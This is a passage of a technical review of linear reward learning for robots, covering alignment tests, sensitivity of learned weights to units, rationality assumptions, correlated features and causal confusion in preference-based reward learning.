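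The proof has a gap when the human is indifferent between some actions. Suppose the robot can choose to visit a charging dock on the wide detour, C. The dock is a third feature, with a weight of 0 for the human and 8 for the robot, and the other two weights are 1 for both. The test compares B with C assuming that the robot will then follow the human's plan and skip the dock, so B wins by 5 and the robot passes the test. But the robot would actually take the detour and visit the dock, for a reward of −10 instead of −13 for B. The human would prefer B, because the detour takes six seconds longer and the dock is worth nothing to them. The theorem holds if the human has a single best action in every state.

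The tester must also assume that the robot is rational. Without this assumption, if the tester can only watch what the robot does, no finite number of observations can prove that it is aligned, because a robot that acts at random could happen to choose correctly every time it is watched.

### Testing the tests

In one of Brown and colleagues' gridworlds, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal with a reward of 50. The reward is −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for each water cell. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational robot. The first tests whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary cells, and the second tests whether it prefers ordinary cells to water.

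On random grids, tests of a robot's weights or preferences identified every misaligned robot, as the theory predicts, since these robots were rational and used the right features. Tests that checked only which action a robot would take in selected states sometimes passed a misaligned one. The most accurate of these used states along informative example trajectories and was almost always right. Another used states where a wrong move would lose a lot of reward, and it needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the number of features stayed the same.

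Brown and colleagues then turned to simulated driving, with people who cannot write down their weights. The person answers a series of preference queries, and the program turns the answers into a test, leaving out duplicates, near-ties and questions that the others make redundant. With simulated people, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these needed only six of the person's 100 answers. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

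The six-question result is less impressive than it sounds, because these figures measure agreement with a simulated person's answers rather than driving. Brown and colleagues counted a reward as aligned if it agreed with that person on all the clear-cut questions in a pool of over 1,000, so a perfect test predicts the answers to the rest of the pool. They also note that comparing two poor trajectories can make a test too strict. In the corridor, for example, people with weights (1, 1) and (1, 5) disagree about A and C, but both want B.

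In a small pilot, the researchers answered the questions themselves, and the resulting test was 72% accurate. They had aimed for about half of the rewards to be aligned, so guessing would score roughly 50%. They judged whether each reward was actually aligned by checking whether its best trajectory seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", because a reward can produce one good trajectory and still go wrong in situations that the trajectory never reaches.

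Brown and colleagues also proved that a tester who can build artificial environments needs only two to verify a rational robot, within a tolerance, everywhere that the same reward applies. The tester scales the rewards so that the human's worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the robot can either stay put or take a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. For a state worth 0.6, the first environment might offer a 59.5% chance of the best state, where the robot should stay, and the second a 60.5% chance, where it should gamble. A robot that passes both tests must value the state at between 0.595 and 0.605. Brown and colleagues count this as two queries, but each query requires the robot's complete policy, so the tester must check two answers for almost every state.

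### Distance to the nearest boundary

A designer can also work out how wrong the learned weights would have to be to change the robot's behaviour. In the original corridor with w = (1, 1), the weight on closeness could fall by a third or rise to six times its value before the robot stopped choosing B. With w = (1, 5), it could rise by only 20%. The first vector is 11° from the nearest boundary and the second is less than 2° away. The percentages are more useful than the angles, because changing a feature's units from seconds to minutes changes the angles but not the percentages.

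Varying one weight at a time can miss changes in behaviour that happen when weights vary together. Starting from (1, 1), either the weight on travel time can rise to 1.5 or the weight on closeness can fall to 0.67 without changing the robot's behaviour. But if they change together to 1.4 and 0.7, the ratio of the closeness weight to the travel-time weight drops to 0.5 and the robot takes A. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) makes the same point about standard planning software, whose built-in sensitivity analysis varies the reward separately for each state and action. The exact boundary comes from a set of linear inequalities that the reward function as a whole must satisfy.

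The designer can compare this distance with the uncertainty that remains after learning. If a boundary runs through the middle of the plausible weight vectors, it is worth asking the person about the two trajectories on either side of it.

In a large problem, the nearest boundary may concern only a small part of the robot's behaviour. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a small change in action values can alter the best action only in states where that action is slightly better than the second best. A designer could list these states and inspect each one. The list would apply only to the environment that produced it, and even a parked cart could change it.

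### When the robot can choose from a continuous range of paths

Sharp boundaries require a finite set of options. Suppose instead that the robot can spend any time c from 0 to 4 seconds close to the bystander, and that the trip then takes 10 + (4 − c)²/2 seconds. A and C are still the extremes, but a smooth curve of options now joins them. The best c is 4 minus the trade-off ratio, so a ratio of 1 gives three seconds of closeness and a ratio of 2 gives two. Every ratio from 0 to 4 has its own best path. All ratios above 4 produce the same behaviour, the wide detour, so one region remains.

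On the curve, small errors in the weights produce small changes in the path, and a designer can ask which weights lead to nearly the same result. In this example, if a second of travel counts as one unit of reward, at least one of the paths for ratios 1 and 3 comes within half a unit of the best reward for every ratio from 0 to 4.

Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, developed a general way to choose such a set. They prove that the lowest achievable cost is a continuous function of the weights, and use the shape of that function to limit how much worse a stored path can be than the best one. Evenly spaced weights are often a poor choice. In their tests on vehicle paths that trade length against discomfort, evenly spaced weights produced many paths that were almost the same.

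The regions can persist even when the robot's controls are continuous. In their later work on maximum regret, Wilde and colleagues sampled 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car that could steer and accelerate freely. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few narrow clusters. This may be because some driving decisions are still either-or, such as passing another car on the left or the right.

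## Does a larger weight mean a more important feature?

If the designer of the corridor robot records travel time in minutes instead of seconds, the small detour scores −0.2 on feature 1 instead of −12, so the weight on that feature has to rise from 1 to 60 to keep the totals the same. The weight vector changes from (1, 1) to (60, 1). The rewards of A, B and C are still −14, −13 and −18, and the robot still takes B, but a reader who ranks features by weight would now put travel time far ahead of closeness. If the designer instead recorded only closeness in minutes, the vector would be (1, 60) and the ranking would be reversed.

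Economists who study how people choose between products or routes have the same problem. In *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, Hess (2026) gives the example of changing the units in a travel model from minutes to hours and from pounds to pence. The time coefficient rises by a factor of 60 and the cost coefficient falls by a factor of 100, but the model fits the data exactly as well as before, and Hess remarks that nobody would call it a different model.

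A trade-off ratio avoids this problem as long as the designer states its units. With weights of (60, 1), a second of closeness is worth 1/60 of a minute of travel, which is still one second.

### Size and reliability

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every trajectory's reward by that number, so the best trajectory stays the best. A robot with weights (10, 10) drives the same way as one with (1, 1). The length of the weight vector matters only when a learner uses the weights to model people's choices, and that model multiplies the length by the rationality coefficient β.

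Maximum entropy gave weights of (0.443, 0.713) for the demonstrator who chose A on 20% of runs, B on 70% and C on 10%. A second person with the same tastes but half the reliability would choose A 28% of the time, B 52% and C 20%. The same algorithm, with β fixed at 1, would give this person weights of (0.22, 0.36). The ratio of the second weight to the first is 1.61 for both people, but a designer comparing the two vectors might conclude that the second person cares half as much about both delay and crowding, when that person is only less consistent.

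Helveston (2022), in *logitr*, a paper on software for fitting choice models, explains how economists deal with this. A person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its attributes plus a random error of size σ, which corresponds to the temperature, 1/β. Doubling σ and all the weights leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine both. Economists usually divide everything by σ. The resulting coefficients have no units, and an analyst can't compare them between datasets, because people in one dataset may have been more erratic. Dividing each coefficient by the one for price cancels σ and gives an amount of money, which the analyst can compare. According to Hess, if everyone shares the same coefficients, estimating these amounts directly gives the same estimates and standard errors as dividing afterwards.

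A ratio can become extremely large when its denominator might be close to zero. Helveston warns that if two coefficients both vary normally across a population, their ratio can have an infinite variance. The corridor robot has a similar problem if, before asking any questions, it treats all angles from 0° to 90° as equally likely. Its average trade-off ratio is then infinite, even though half of the probability lies between 0.41 and 2.41. A designer should ask for the median and a range instead of the average.

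A learner can separate β from w only if something else fixes the size of w. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person their own β, treats the fitted vector as an estimate of β times the true weights, and divides it by a separate estimate of β. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) measures all utilities in multiples of a fixed number of game tokens, so that β means the same thing in every game.

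Robot-learning papers often rescale w to length 1 instead, but its original length depends on the units. For a person with weights (1, 1) in seconds and a β of 1, this convention gives a β of 1.41. With travel time in minutes, the same person has a β of 60, despite being no more rational.

### When a change of units changes what the robot learns

So far, the designer has changed the weights along with the units. A learning algorithm that starts from the new features may not adjust the weights in the same way.

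Maximum likelihood without a penalty compensates exactly for a change in a feature's units. With travel time in minutes, the first demonstrator's weights are (26.6, 0.713) instead of (0.443, 0.713), and the model predicts the same 20%, 70% and 10%. In general, if a designer multiplies a feature's values by c, maximum likelihood divides its weight by c, so the feature contributes as much to the reward as before.

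The first step of Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm sets the weights to the demonstrator's feature expectations minus those of the first policy. Multiplying a feature by c therefore also multiplies its weight by c, and multiplies its contribution to the reward, which is the weight times the feature, by c².

Suppose the demonstrator always takes B and the robot's random first policy picks A or C with equal probability. The difference in seconds is (2, 1). The table shows how the designer's choice of units affects what the robot does next:

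| Units | First weights | The same weights, per second | Robot's next trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features in seconds | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | A |
| Closeness in half-seconds | (2, 2) | (2, 4) | B |
| Travel time in minutes | (0.033, 1) | (0.00056, 1) | C |

The algorithm recovers in this case. When the robot's next trajectory is A or C, one more round gives weights with a ratio of 2 per second, and the robot takes B. But the weights from intermediate rounds depend heavily on the units, and on a larger problem a designer may well pick a policy from one of those rounds.

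*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that the units also affect the algorithm's guarantee. It calls the scale of the features a hidden assumption and gives an example in which the robot's feature expectations stay within ε of the demonstrator's, but its performance becomes arbitrarily worse than the demonstrator's as the true scale moves away from the one the algorithm used. In the corridor, a difference of 0.1 in travel time is a tenth of a second if time is measured in seconds, but six seconds if it is measured in minutes. Abbeel and Ng do state a limit on the size of the true weights, so the assumption is not completely hidden, but the demonstrations can't show whether the limit holds.

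Penalties on large weights cause a similar problem. For a demonstrator who always takes B, maximum entropy with a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights gave a ratio of 1.78 when both features were in seconds. With travel time in minutes, that feature needs a weight 60 times as large to have the same effect, which the penalty strongly discourages. The learned weights are about (0.20, 0.26). They look almost equal, but with both features converted to seconds their ratio is about 75. Under these weights the best trajectory is C, which the demonstrator never took. Making the penalty ten times weaker lowers the ratio only to about 10, and C is still best.

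A starting belief over unit-length weight vectors, which is common in preference learning, has the same defect. If the belief is spread evenly over the angles, C has an 11% chance of being the person's best trajectory when travel time is measured in seconds and a 94% chance when it is measured in minutes. With minutes, the robot is nearly sure, before the person has answered any questions, that they want the wide detour.

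### Putting features on a common scale

Researchers therefore usually rescale the features before learning. Abbeel and Ng require each feature to lie between 0 and 1. The size of a weight is then the most its feature can change the reward in a single step, assuming the robot can reach both ends of the range.

In their 2019 experiments on easy questions, Bıyık and colleagues scaled each feature to have a variance of 1 when the robot acts at random. In the corridor, a robot that picks among the three trajectories at random has a standard deviation of 3.40 seconds in travel time and 1.70 in closeness, so weights of (1, 1) would become (3.40, 1.70). The scaled weights no longer depend on the unit of time, but they do depend on what the robot does when it acts at random. For example, if random driving almost never produces a collision, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives each collision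 a huge feature value.

The scaling also affects how reliable the simulated people are. Their true weights have length 1 and the choice formula has no β, so the features alone determine how far apart two options seem. Bıyık and colleagues mention in an appendix that learning a temperature "can ease the feature design".

Another approach is to express all the weights in one familiar unit. For the taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues converted the learned weights to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, so a mile of interstate counts as about 55 seconds. Each additional road segment then counts as 1.4 seconds, whatever its length. These numbers are easy to read, but they all depend on the interstate weight. If traffic jams have inflated that weight, every other weight comes out too small in seconds.

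Wilde and colleagues also use time as the common unit in their work on equivalence regions. They object to how earlier preference learning models the person, using an exponential formula in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the absolute difference in reward between two paths. Under this formula, a person with weights (1, 1) and β = 1 prefers B to A 73% of the time. If the corridor were ten times as long, with every time multiplied by ten, that figure would rise to 99.995%. People probably judge differences at least partly in proportion to the totals, so such near-perfect accuracy is hard to believe.

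Wilde and colleagues found that the same β gave simulated users different accuracy in different scenarios, so they had to tune it by hand for each one to keep accuracy at about 90%. Their own model uses a fixed probability of a correct answer, p, which doesn't depend on the scale of the features. In simulations with p at 0.7 or 0.85, a learner whose estimate of p was off by 0.1 in either direction did about as well as one that knew the true value. They acknowledge that a fixed p implies errors are equally likely on easy questions and near-ties, so the learner may not make full use of accurate answers.

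### Assuming the wrong reliability

Many methods set β to 1. If the weights can take any size without penalty, this does not change their ratios. A learner that assumes a β twice the true value finds weights half as large, so the product of β and the weights stays the same.

The errors don't cancel if the learner also fixes the length of w. The demonstrator with weights (0.443, 0.713) has a β of 0.84 once the vector is scaled to length 1. A maximum-likelihood learner restricted to unit-length vectors finds the correct ratio, 1.61, if it assumes this value. It finds 0.90 if it assumes a β six times too high, and 0.87 if it assumes one six times too low. The robot still takes B in both cases, but the designer would conclude that this person minds a second of closeness less than a second of delay, when they mind it considerably more.

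*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested wrong values of β in a grid of coloured cells, where each colour had one weight and the weight vector had length 1. Simulated people gave demonstrations, compared trajectories or stopped the robot partway. One learner assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β by asking each person to pursue four known rewards and collecting five pieces of feedback for each. When people were very unreliable, the second learner lost much less reward than the first and did about as well as one that used the true β.

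Assuming too high a β did more damage than assuming too low a one. This makes sense for a learner that keeps a belief over many possible weights, because a high β makes it treat every answer as strong evidence, even a mistaken one. Suppose someone with weights (1, 1) picks A over B by mistake. Their true weights give this answer a 27% chance if the learner assumes a β of 1, but only about 0.005% if it assumes a β of 10, so at the higher β one mistake nearly rules out the true weights.

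Ghosal and colleagues add that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the corridor gives a counterexample. A person with weights in the direction (1, 1) who makes no mistakes always takes B. With β = 1 and weight vectors of length 1, the probability of B is 66% under the person's direction and 75% under the direction (1, 2), so the true direction is not the maximum-likelihood estimate. A low β is a cautious assumption, but it doesn't guarantee accurate weights.

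Ghosal and colleagues report in their appendix that when the assumed β was too low, the robot behaved about as well as with the correct value, but its weights were further from the true ones. They suggest this is because adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour the same. Another likely reason is that the learner outputs the average of its belief, and averaging unit-length vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector.

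Estimating β also helped when people had some kinds of systematic bias, such as shortsightedness, but not when they were too optimistic about the outcomes of their actions. In a study of seven real people, it improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls, but made little difference to learning from comparisons. Estimating β requires people to pursue a reward that someone else has given them, which Ghosal and colleagues accept may be impractical in many settings.

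Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this kind of test with a newer method that learns a probability distribution over rewards. They simulated experts at four levels of reliability, from random to optimal, and trained the method on each with all four values of β. With little data, the method did best when β was set for a less reliable expert than the simulated one. With more demonstrations, using the correct β mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still generally safer than an overestimate. They measured how much probability the method gave to the best action, so the results show little about how accurate the learned rewards were.

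A single β may also be too simple. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β when learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs, so that comparisons that probably reflect a bias have less influence. In a linear reward, this would change the ratios between the weights as well as their size, because some comparisons would count more than others.

### Weight times spread

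A better measure of a feature's importance is its weight multiplied by how much the feature varies among the trajectories the robot can choose from. In the corridor, travel time varies by 8 seconds and closeness by 4, so with weights of (1, 1), travel time can change the reward by 8 and closeness by 4. If travel time is measured in minutes, its weight becomes 60 and its range 8/60, and the product is still 8. If the person is half as reliable, both products may be half as large, but travel time still accounts for two thirds of their sum. With weights of (1, 5), the products are 8 and 20, so closeness is more important by this measure.

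Abbeel and Ng reported a "nasty" driver with a weight of 0.2340 on collisions and 0.0487 on the middle lane. The five demonstrated driving styles can serve as a rough guide to what the car is able to do. Across them, time in collision ranges from 0 to 11.7%, and time in the middle lane from 0.3% to 100%. Multiplying each weight by its feature's range gives 0.027 for collisions and 0.049 for the middle lane. By this measure, the middle lane matters more than collisions, even though the driver's whole aim is to crash.

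That conclusion is wrong, because a car that leaves the middle lane has to go somewhere else. If it moves to the right lane, it loses 0.0487 and gains 0.0576 per unit of time, a net gain of only 0.009. Multiplying each weight by its feature's spread ignores that the features change together.

The result also depends on which trajectories the designer includes. If the corridor robot could also wait five minutes for the person to leave, the spread in travel time would grow from 8 seconds to about 300. Travel time would then seem overwhelmingly important because of an option that a robot with weights of (1, 1) would never choose. A feature that never varies gets a score of zero. For example, if a separate safety layer blocks every trajectory that leads to a collision, collisions have no influence on the robot's choice, even though the person may care about them most.

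A designer can avoid some of these problems by comparing two trajectories and multiplying each weight by how much its feature differs between them. With weights of (1, 1), B scores higher than A because of closeness and higher than C because of travel time. Neither feature is therefore more important in this corridor, even though travel time has twice the spread.

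## What happens to individual weights when features move together?

Comparing two trajectories feature by feature is useful only if the learning algorithm has divided the reward correctly between the features. If two features always change together in the training data, the algorithm has no basis for dividing the reward between them.

Suppose the person in the corridor is now sitting on a chair, and the designer adds a third feature, minus the number of seconds the robot spends within 1 m of the chair. While the person stays seated, this feature equals feature 2 on every trajectory: −4 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The total reward is therefore

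w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ = w₁φ₁ + (w₂ + w₃)φ₂.

Demonstrations and preference queries can reveal only the sum w₂ + w₃. If w₁ is 1 and the sum is 1, the weights on the person and the chair could be (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) or (2, −1), and all three predict the same choices. A designer would conclude from (0.5, 0.5) that the person and the chair matter equally, but from (2, −1) that the person matters twice as much as travel time and that the robot should seek out the chair.

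The difference affects the robot's behaviour once the person stands up. Suppose they stay where they are and a colleague takes the chair away, so feature 3 is zero on every trajectory. Someone who minds a second of closeness as much as a second of delay still wants B. With (0.5, 0.5), A earns −12 and B −12.5, so the robot drives straight past them. With (2, −1), A earns −18 and B −14, so the robot takes the small detour.

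The odd-looking weights do better here, but they cause trouble if the person walks off and leaves the chair behind. Each second beside the empty chair then earns one unit of reward, which cancels the penalty for a second of travel time, so the robot could park there for an hour without lowering its total reward. With (3, −2), which fits the training data just as well, the robot would maximise its reward by never leaving.

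### How the algorithm splits the weight

The algorithm still has to output specific weights, and a penalty on large weights often determines which ones. A squared penalty gives (0.5, 0.5), because an equal split has the smallest sum of squares. Gradient ascent without a penalty also splits the weight equally if both weights start at zero, because they get the same update at every step.

Duplicating a feature can reverse the ranking of features by weight. For a demonstrator who always takes B, maximum entropy with a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights gave weights of about (0.65, 1.17) for travel time and closeness. With the chair added, it gives about (0.73, 0.69, 0.69). A designer who ranks features by weight would now put travel time first, even though the total weight on closeness has risen to 1.38. The total rises because two weights of 0.69 incur half the penalty of a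 single weight of 1.38.

A penalty on the weights' absolute values rules out (2, −1), whose absolute values add up to 3. But the penalty is the same for all splits without negative weights, such as (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), so the result depends on details of the software. If the designer records the chair feature in half-seconds, its values double and it needs only half the weight to have the same effect. The penalty then puts all the weight on the chair and none on the person.

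The designer could make the output tidier by deleting the chair feature, but would then be assuming that nobody minds the robot being near the chair. The data don't support this assumption any more than the others.

### When features almost coincide

In practice, two features rarely match perfectly. The person might lean forward or get up for a moment, which provides a little information about how to divide the weight between the features. A Bayesian learner, which keeps a belief over all possible weights, would still be largely uncertain about the division.

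Suppose a person has answered 100 preference queries, the weight on travel time is already known, and the learner starts with no other information. In a typical query, the two options differ by two seconds in closeness to the person and by about 1.8 or 2.2 seconds in closeness to the chair. The person picks the better option 72% of the time. Under the usual large-sample approximation, the estimate of w₂ + w₃ then has a standard deviation of about 0.11, but the separate estimates of w₂ and w₃ each have a standard deviation of about 1.1.

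On a plot of w₂ against w₃, this belief is a narrow ridge along the line w₂ + w₃ = 1, about 20 times as long as it is wide. Knowing each weight as precisely as the sum would take about 10,000 answers of the same kind. If the software outputs only the belief's average, the designer sees two ordinary-looking numbers and no sign of the ridge.

When the dependence between features is exact, the weights can move any distance in some directions without changing how well they fit the demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for linear rewards these directions are the same whatever the weights are, so a designer can look for them before learning the weights.

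### Lanes and taxi miles

Two of the best-known studies in the field have exact dependence among their features. Neither discusses it, but it follows from the feature descriptions.

In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, the car is always in one of three lanes or off the road on the left or right, so the five lane features always add up to 1. Adding the same constant to all five weights raises the reward by that constant at every step, whatever the car does, and therefore doesn't change which policy is best. Here are the lane weights for the "nice" driver, as printed and after adding 0.0439 to each:

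| Position | Printed weight | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|
| Off road, left | −0.0439 | 0 |
| Left lane | 0.0077 | 0.0516 |
| Middle lane | 0.0078 | 0.0517 |
| Right lane | 0.0318 | 0.0757 |
| Off road, right | −0.0035 | 0.0404 |

Both columns make the car drive the same way. Abbeel and Ng mention the negative weights for driving off the road as an example of weights that make sense, but the second column has no negative weights. The ratios also differ, with the right lane's weight about four times the middle lane's in the first column and about one and a half times in the second. Only the differences between positions stay the same, such as the 0.024 by which the right lane's weight exceeds the middle lane's.

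The printed weights add up to zero, which makes them the shortest of the equivalent weight vectors. To make the weights easier to compare, a designer could set one lane's weight to zero and state the others relative to it.

The collision weight may have the same problem. It belongs to one of ten features that record the distance to the nearest car in the current lane, rounded to a whole number of car lengths from −7 to +2. If exactly one of the ten features is always on, a designer could add a constant to all ten weights and give the collision weight either sign. Abbeel and Ng don't explain how they coded moments with no car in range, so we can't tell whether this condition holds.

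Adding a constant is harmless on the highway because the car's actions don't affect when the drive ends. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, notes that such shifts are safe only when the length of a run is fixed or otherwise controlled. A taxi trip ends at its destination, so a bonus for every mile would favour longer routes.

The features that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes allow a different kind of change to the weights. Each mile is counted once under road type, once under speed category and once under number of lanes, so the miles in each group add up to the length of the route. A designer can therefore subtract any amount from every weight in one of these groups and add it to every weight in another without changing the total reward of any route.

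There is probably a third trade, between segment costs and transition costs. Ziebart and colleagues also learned a fixed cost per road segment and a cost for each kind of transition between segments (straight on, left, right, hard left and hard right). A route always has one more segment than it has transitions. If every transition falls into one of these five categories, taking a second off the segment cost and adding it to all five transition costs would lower the cost of every route by one second, so the best route would stay the same.

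These trades also affect the conversion to seconds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the algorithm learns a penalty of 2 units per mile for interstates and 4 for local roads. The conversion sets a mile of interstate at about 55 seconds, so a mile of local road would come to 110 seconds. Moving one unit per mile from the road types to the speed categories would leave the predicted routes exactly the same, but the penalties would fall to 1 for interstates and 3 for local roads. A mile of local road would then convert to 165 seconds, and the penalty per segment would double from 1.4 to 2.8 seconds.

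The version Ziebart and colleagues plotted depends partly on their optimisation method, which they say acts similarly to an absolute-value penalty. The difference between the costs of interstates and local roads is safer to interpret than either cost alone. But interstates are usually also fast and wide, so some of that difference could move into the speed and lane weights with little effect on how well the model fits.

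### Distractors in preference learning

The taxi trades do not change predictions. But when features only tend to move together, dividing the weight wrongly between them can ruin the robot's behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They chose tasks with a known true reward and sorted the inputs into causal features, which affect that reward, and distractors, which do not.

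To get varied training data, they took a well-trained robot and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. The true reward then labelled every pair from a set of 324 recorded trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They learned a reward from these comparisons, trained a new robot on it, and compared that robot with one trained on the true reward:

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
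|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a fingertip to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was also higher for the poor behaviour than for the good, so the failures did not come from the robot's training.

In the fingertip task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and on effort, but eight of the thirteen inputs are distractors. One is the speed at which the arm turns, which happened to be slightly correlated with reward in the training data. The learned reward gave speed a small positive weight, and the robot folded its arm and spun far faster than any speed in the data. The more distractors Tien and colleagues left in, the worse the robot did, and removing them all drastically improved its performance.

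Every learned reward in the study was a neural network, so the percentages are weak evidence about linear rewards. But the spinning doesn't depend on anything specific to neural networks. A small weight on a feature that the robot can make very large would have the same effect in a weighted sum.

Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, because the misleading feature was causal. Most recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reduce the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A linear function of the signed difference could not represent the correct reward, but a linear reward could if the designer supplied distance as a feature. In the scratching task, success rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a hand-coded feature for whether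 the robot had just scratched the itch, which is a point in favour of named features.

Leaving out a feature that matters also distorts the weights on the others. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The network put more weight on the position of the spoon, and on a joint angle and arm movements that should have had no weight. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. In a linear reward, too, some of a missing feature's weight shifts to the features correlated with it.

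Asking more questions does not necessarily fix this. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of collecting new comparisons from the latest robot and retraining, and the robot still performed poorly. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested methods that choose which questions to ask. In some of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in many recordings still water coincides with having reached the goal.

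Volume removal and information gain often did no better than ordinary preference learning, and the learned reward, again a neural network, frequently rewarded still water. Chen and colleagues did better by sorting the chosen recordings into a complete ranking, though with only five runs per task the statistical evidence is modest. All the methods chose from a fixed set of recordings. If hardly any of those show an agent standing still in the wrong place, even a well-chosen question can't do much to separate the two features.

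### Features that demonstrations taught poorly

A weight can be undetermined even if its feature moves independently of the others, because the demonstrator may not have paid attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(trajectory) is proportional to exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ).

If a feature's β is zero, its weight drops out of the formula and could have any value. Suppose someone with weights (1, 1) gives demonstrations in the original corridor while thinking only about speed, so β is 1 for travel time and 0 for closeness. They take A 88% of the time and B 12%. A learner that assumes a β of 1 for both features finds weights of (1, 0), and the designer concludes that this person doesn't mind robots passing close by.

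Merker and colleagues look for such features by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that the person controlled carefully should vary little. Since some features naturally vary more than others, they simulate robots that optimise each feature and robots that ignore it, then check which group the demonstrations resemble. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

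They tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm carrying a mug. Demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 when people got no guidance and by 0.016 when they had only watched the robot's current behaviour. These changes are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the differences were statistically significant.

This check would probably miss the chair. A demonstrator who carefully keeps the robot away from a seated person also keeps it away from the chair, so both features vary little and look well taught. The calculation treats each feature's variation separately, so it cannot detect that one is a copy of the other.

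In *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with preference queries. They summarise the belief from the demonstrations as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, then edit it so that well-taught features keep their estimates, irrelevant ones get weights close to zero, and the belief about poorly taught features becomes completely flat. The robot chooses queries by information gain, so it asks mostly about the poorly taught features.

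In simulation, this method earned 13.0% more reward than standard preference learning after five queries and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain, 30.8% after four queries, came when a robot carrying a sharp utensil had learned poorly both how far to stay from a person and where to point the tip. Much of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading estimates, but the method can also discard good ones. If it wrongly flags a well-taught feature, the robot starts out worse and needs several answers to recover.

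Merker and colleagues also tell the person which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, the edited belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. The explanations also made the queries easier to answer. But the researchers specified which feature was poorly taught rather than having the robot infer it, and they simulated the original demonstrations.

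Focusing on one feature limits what a reader can learn from the weights. If people compare trajectories only by distance to the laptop, their answers show that they want more distance but not how much height or tilt they would give up for it. In simulation, with a single poorly taught feature, performance peaked after a few such queries and then declined. The weight vector has a maximum length of 1, so as the weight on the queried feature grew, the others had to shrink. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest, which is the trade-off the robot still needed to learn.

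Editing the belief also removes any link between the weights it keeps and those it flattens. In the near-coincidence example, if the method flagged only the chair, it would keep the vague estimate of the weight on the person feature and discard the learner's only precise estimate, which was the sum of the person and chair weights.

### Asking about imagined trajectories

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) breaks the link between features by inventing the trajectories. A language model designs the features and guesses the range of each one's total. The program then draws each total independently and at random from its range, so two features that always move together in the real world no longer do so in the questions. In the corridor, a person might choose between a trajectory with three seconds near them and none near the chair, and one with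 three seconds near the chair and none near them, with equal travel time. A single answer would show which of the two weights is larger.

The researchers tested this on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, after 2,000 noisy simulated answers, the learned and true rewards' rankings of real trajectories had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the program drew raw observations independently instead of using carefully designed features, the correlation in the insulin task fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one true reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for another. The researchers think it fell because many of the raw observations were redundant or irrelevant, and most of the questions were about those.

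These scores can't show whether the method divides weight correctly between features that move together. The true rewards apply only to real states, so the researchers fitted a reward over the designed features to rankings of real trajectories, then used it to simulate answers about invented ones. If two features move together in the real trajectories, the fitted reward may divide the weight between them arbitrarily, and the simulated answers will reflect that division. The final score also uses real trajectories, where a wrong division would make little difference.

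Some features still depend on each other even with independent draws. In groups like the five lanes, where exactly one feature applies at any moment, the program makes the features add up to a fixed total, so a designer can still add the same constant to all their weights. This does not harm behaviour when runs have a fixed length, as they do in these tasks.

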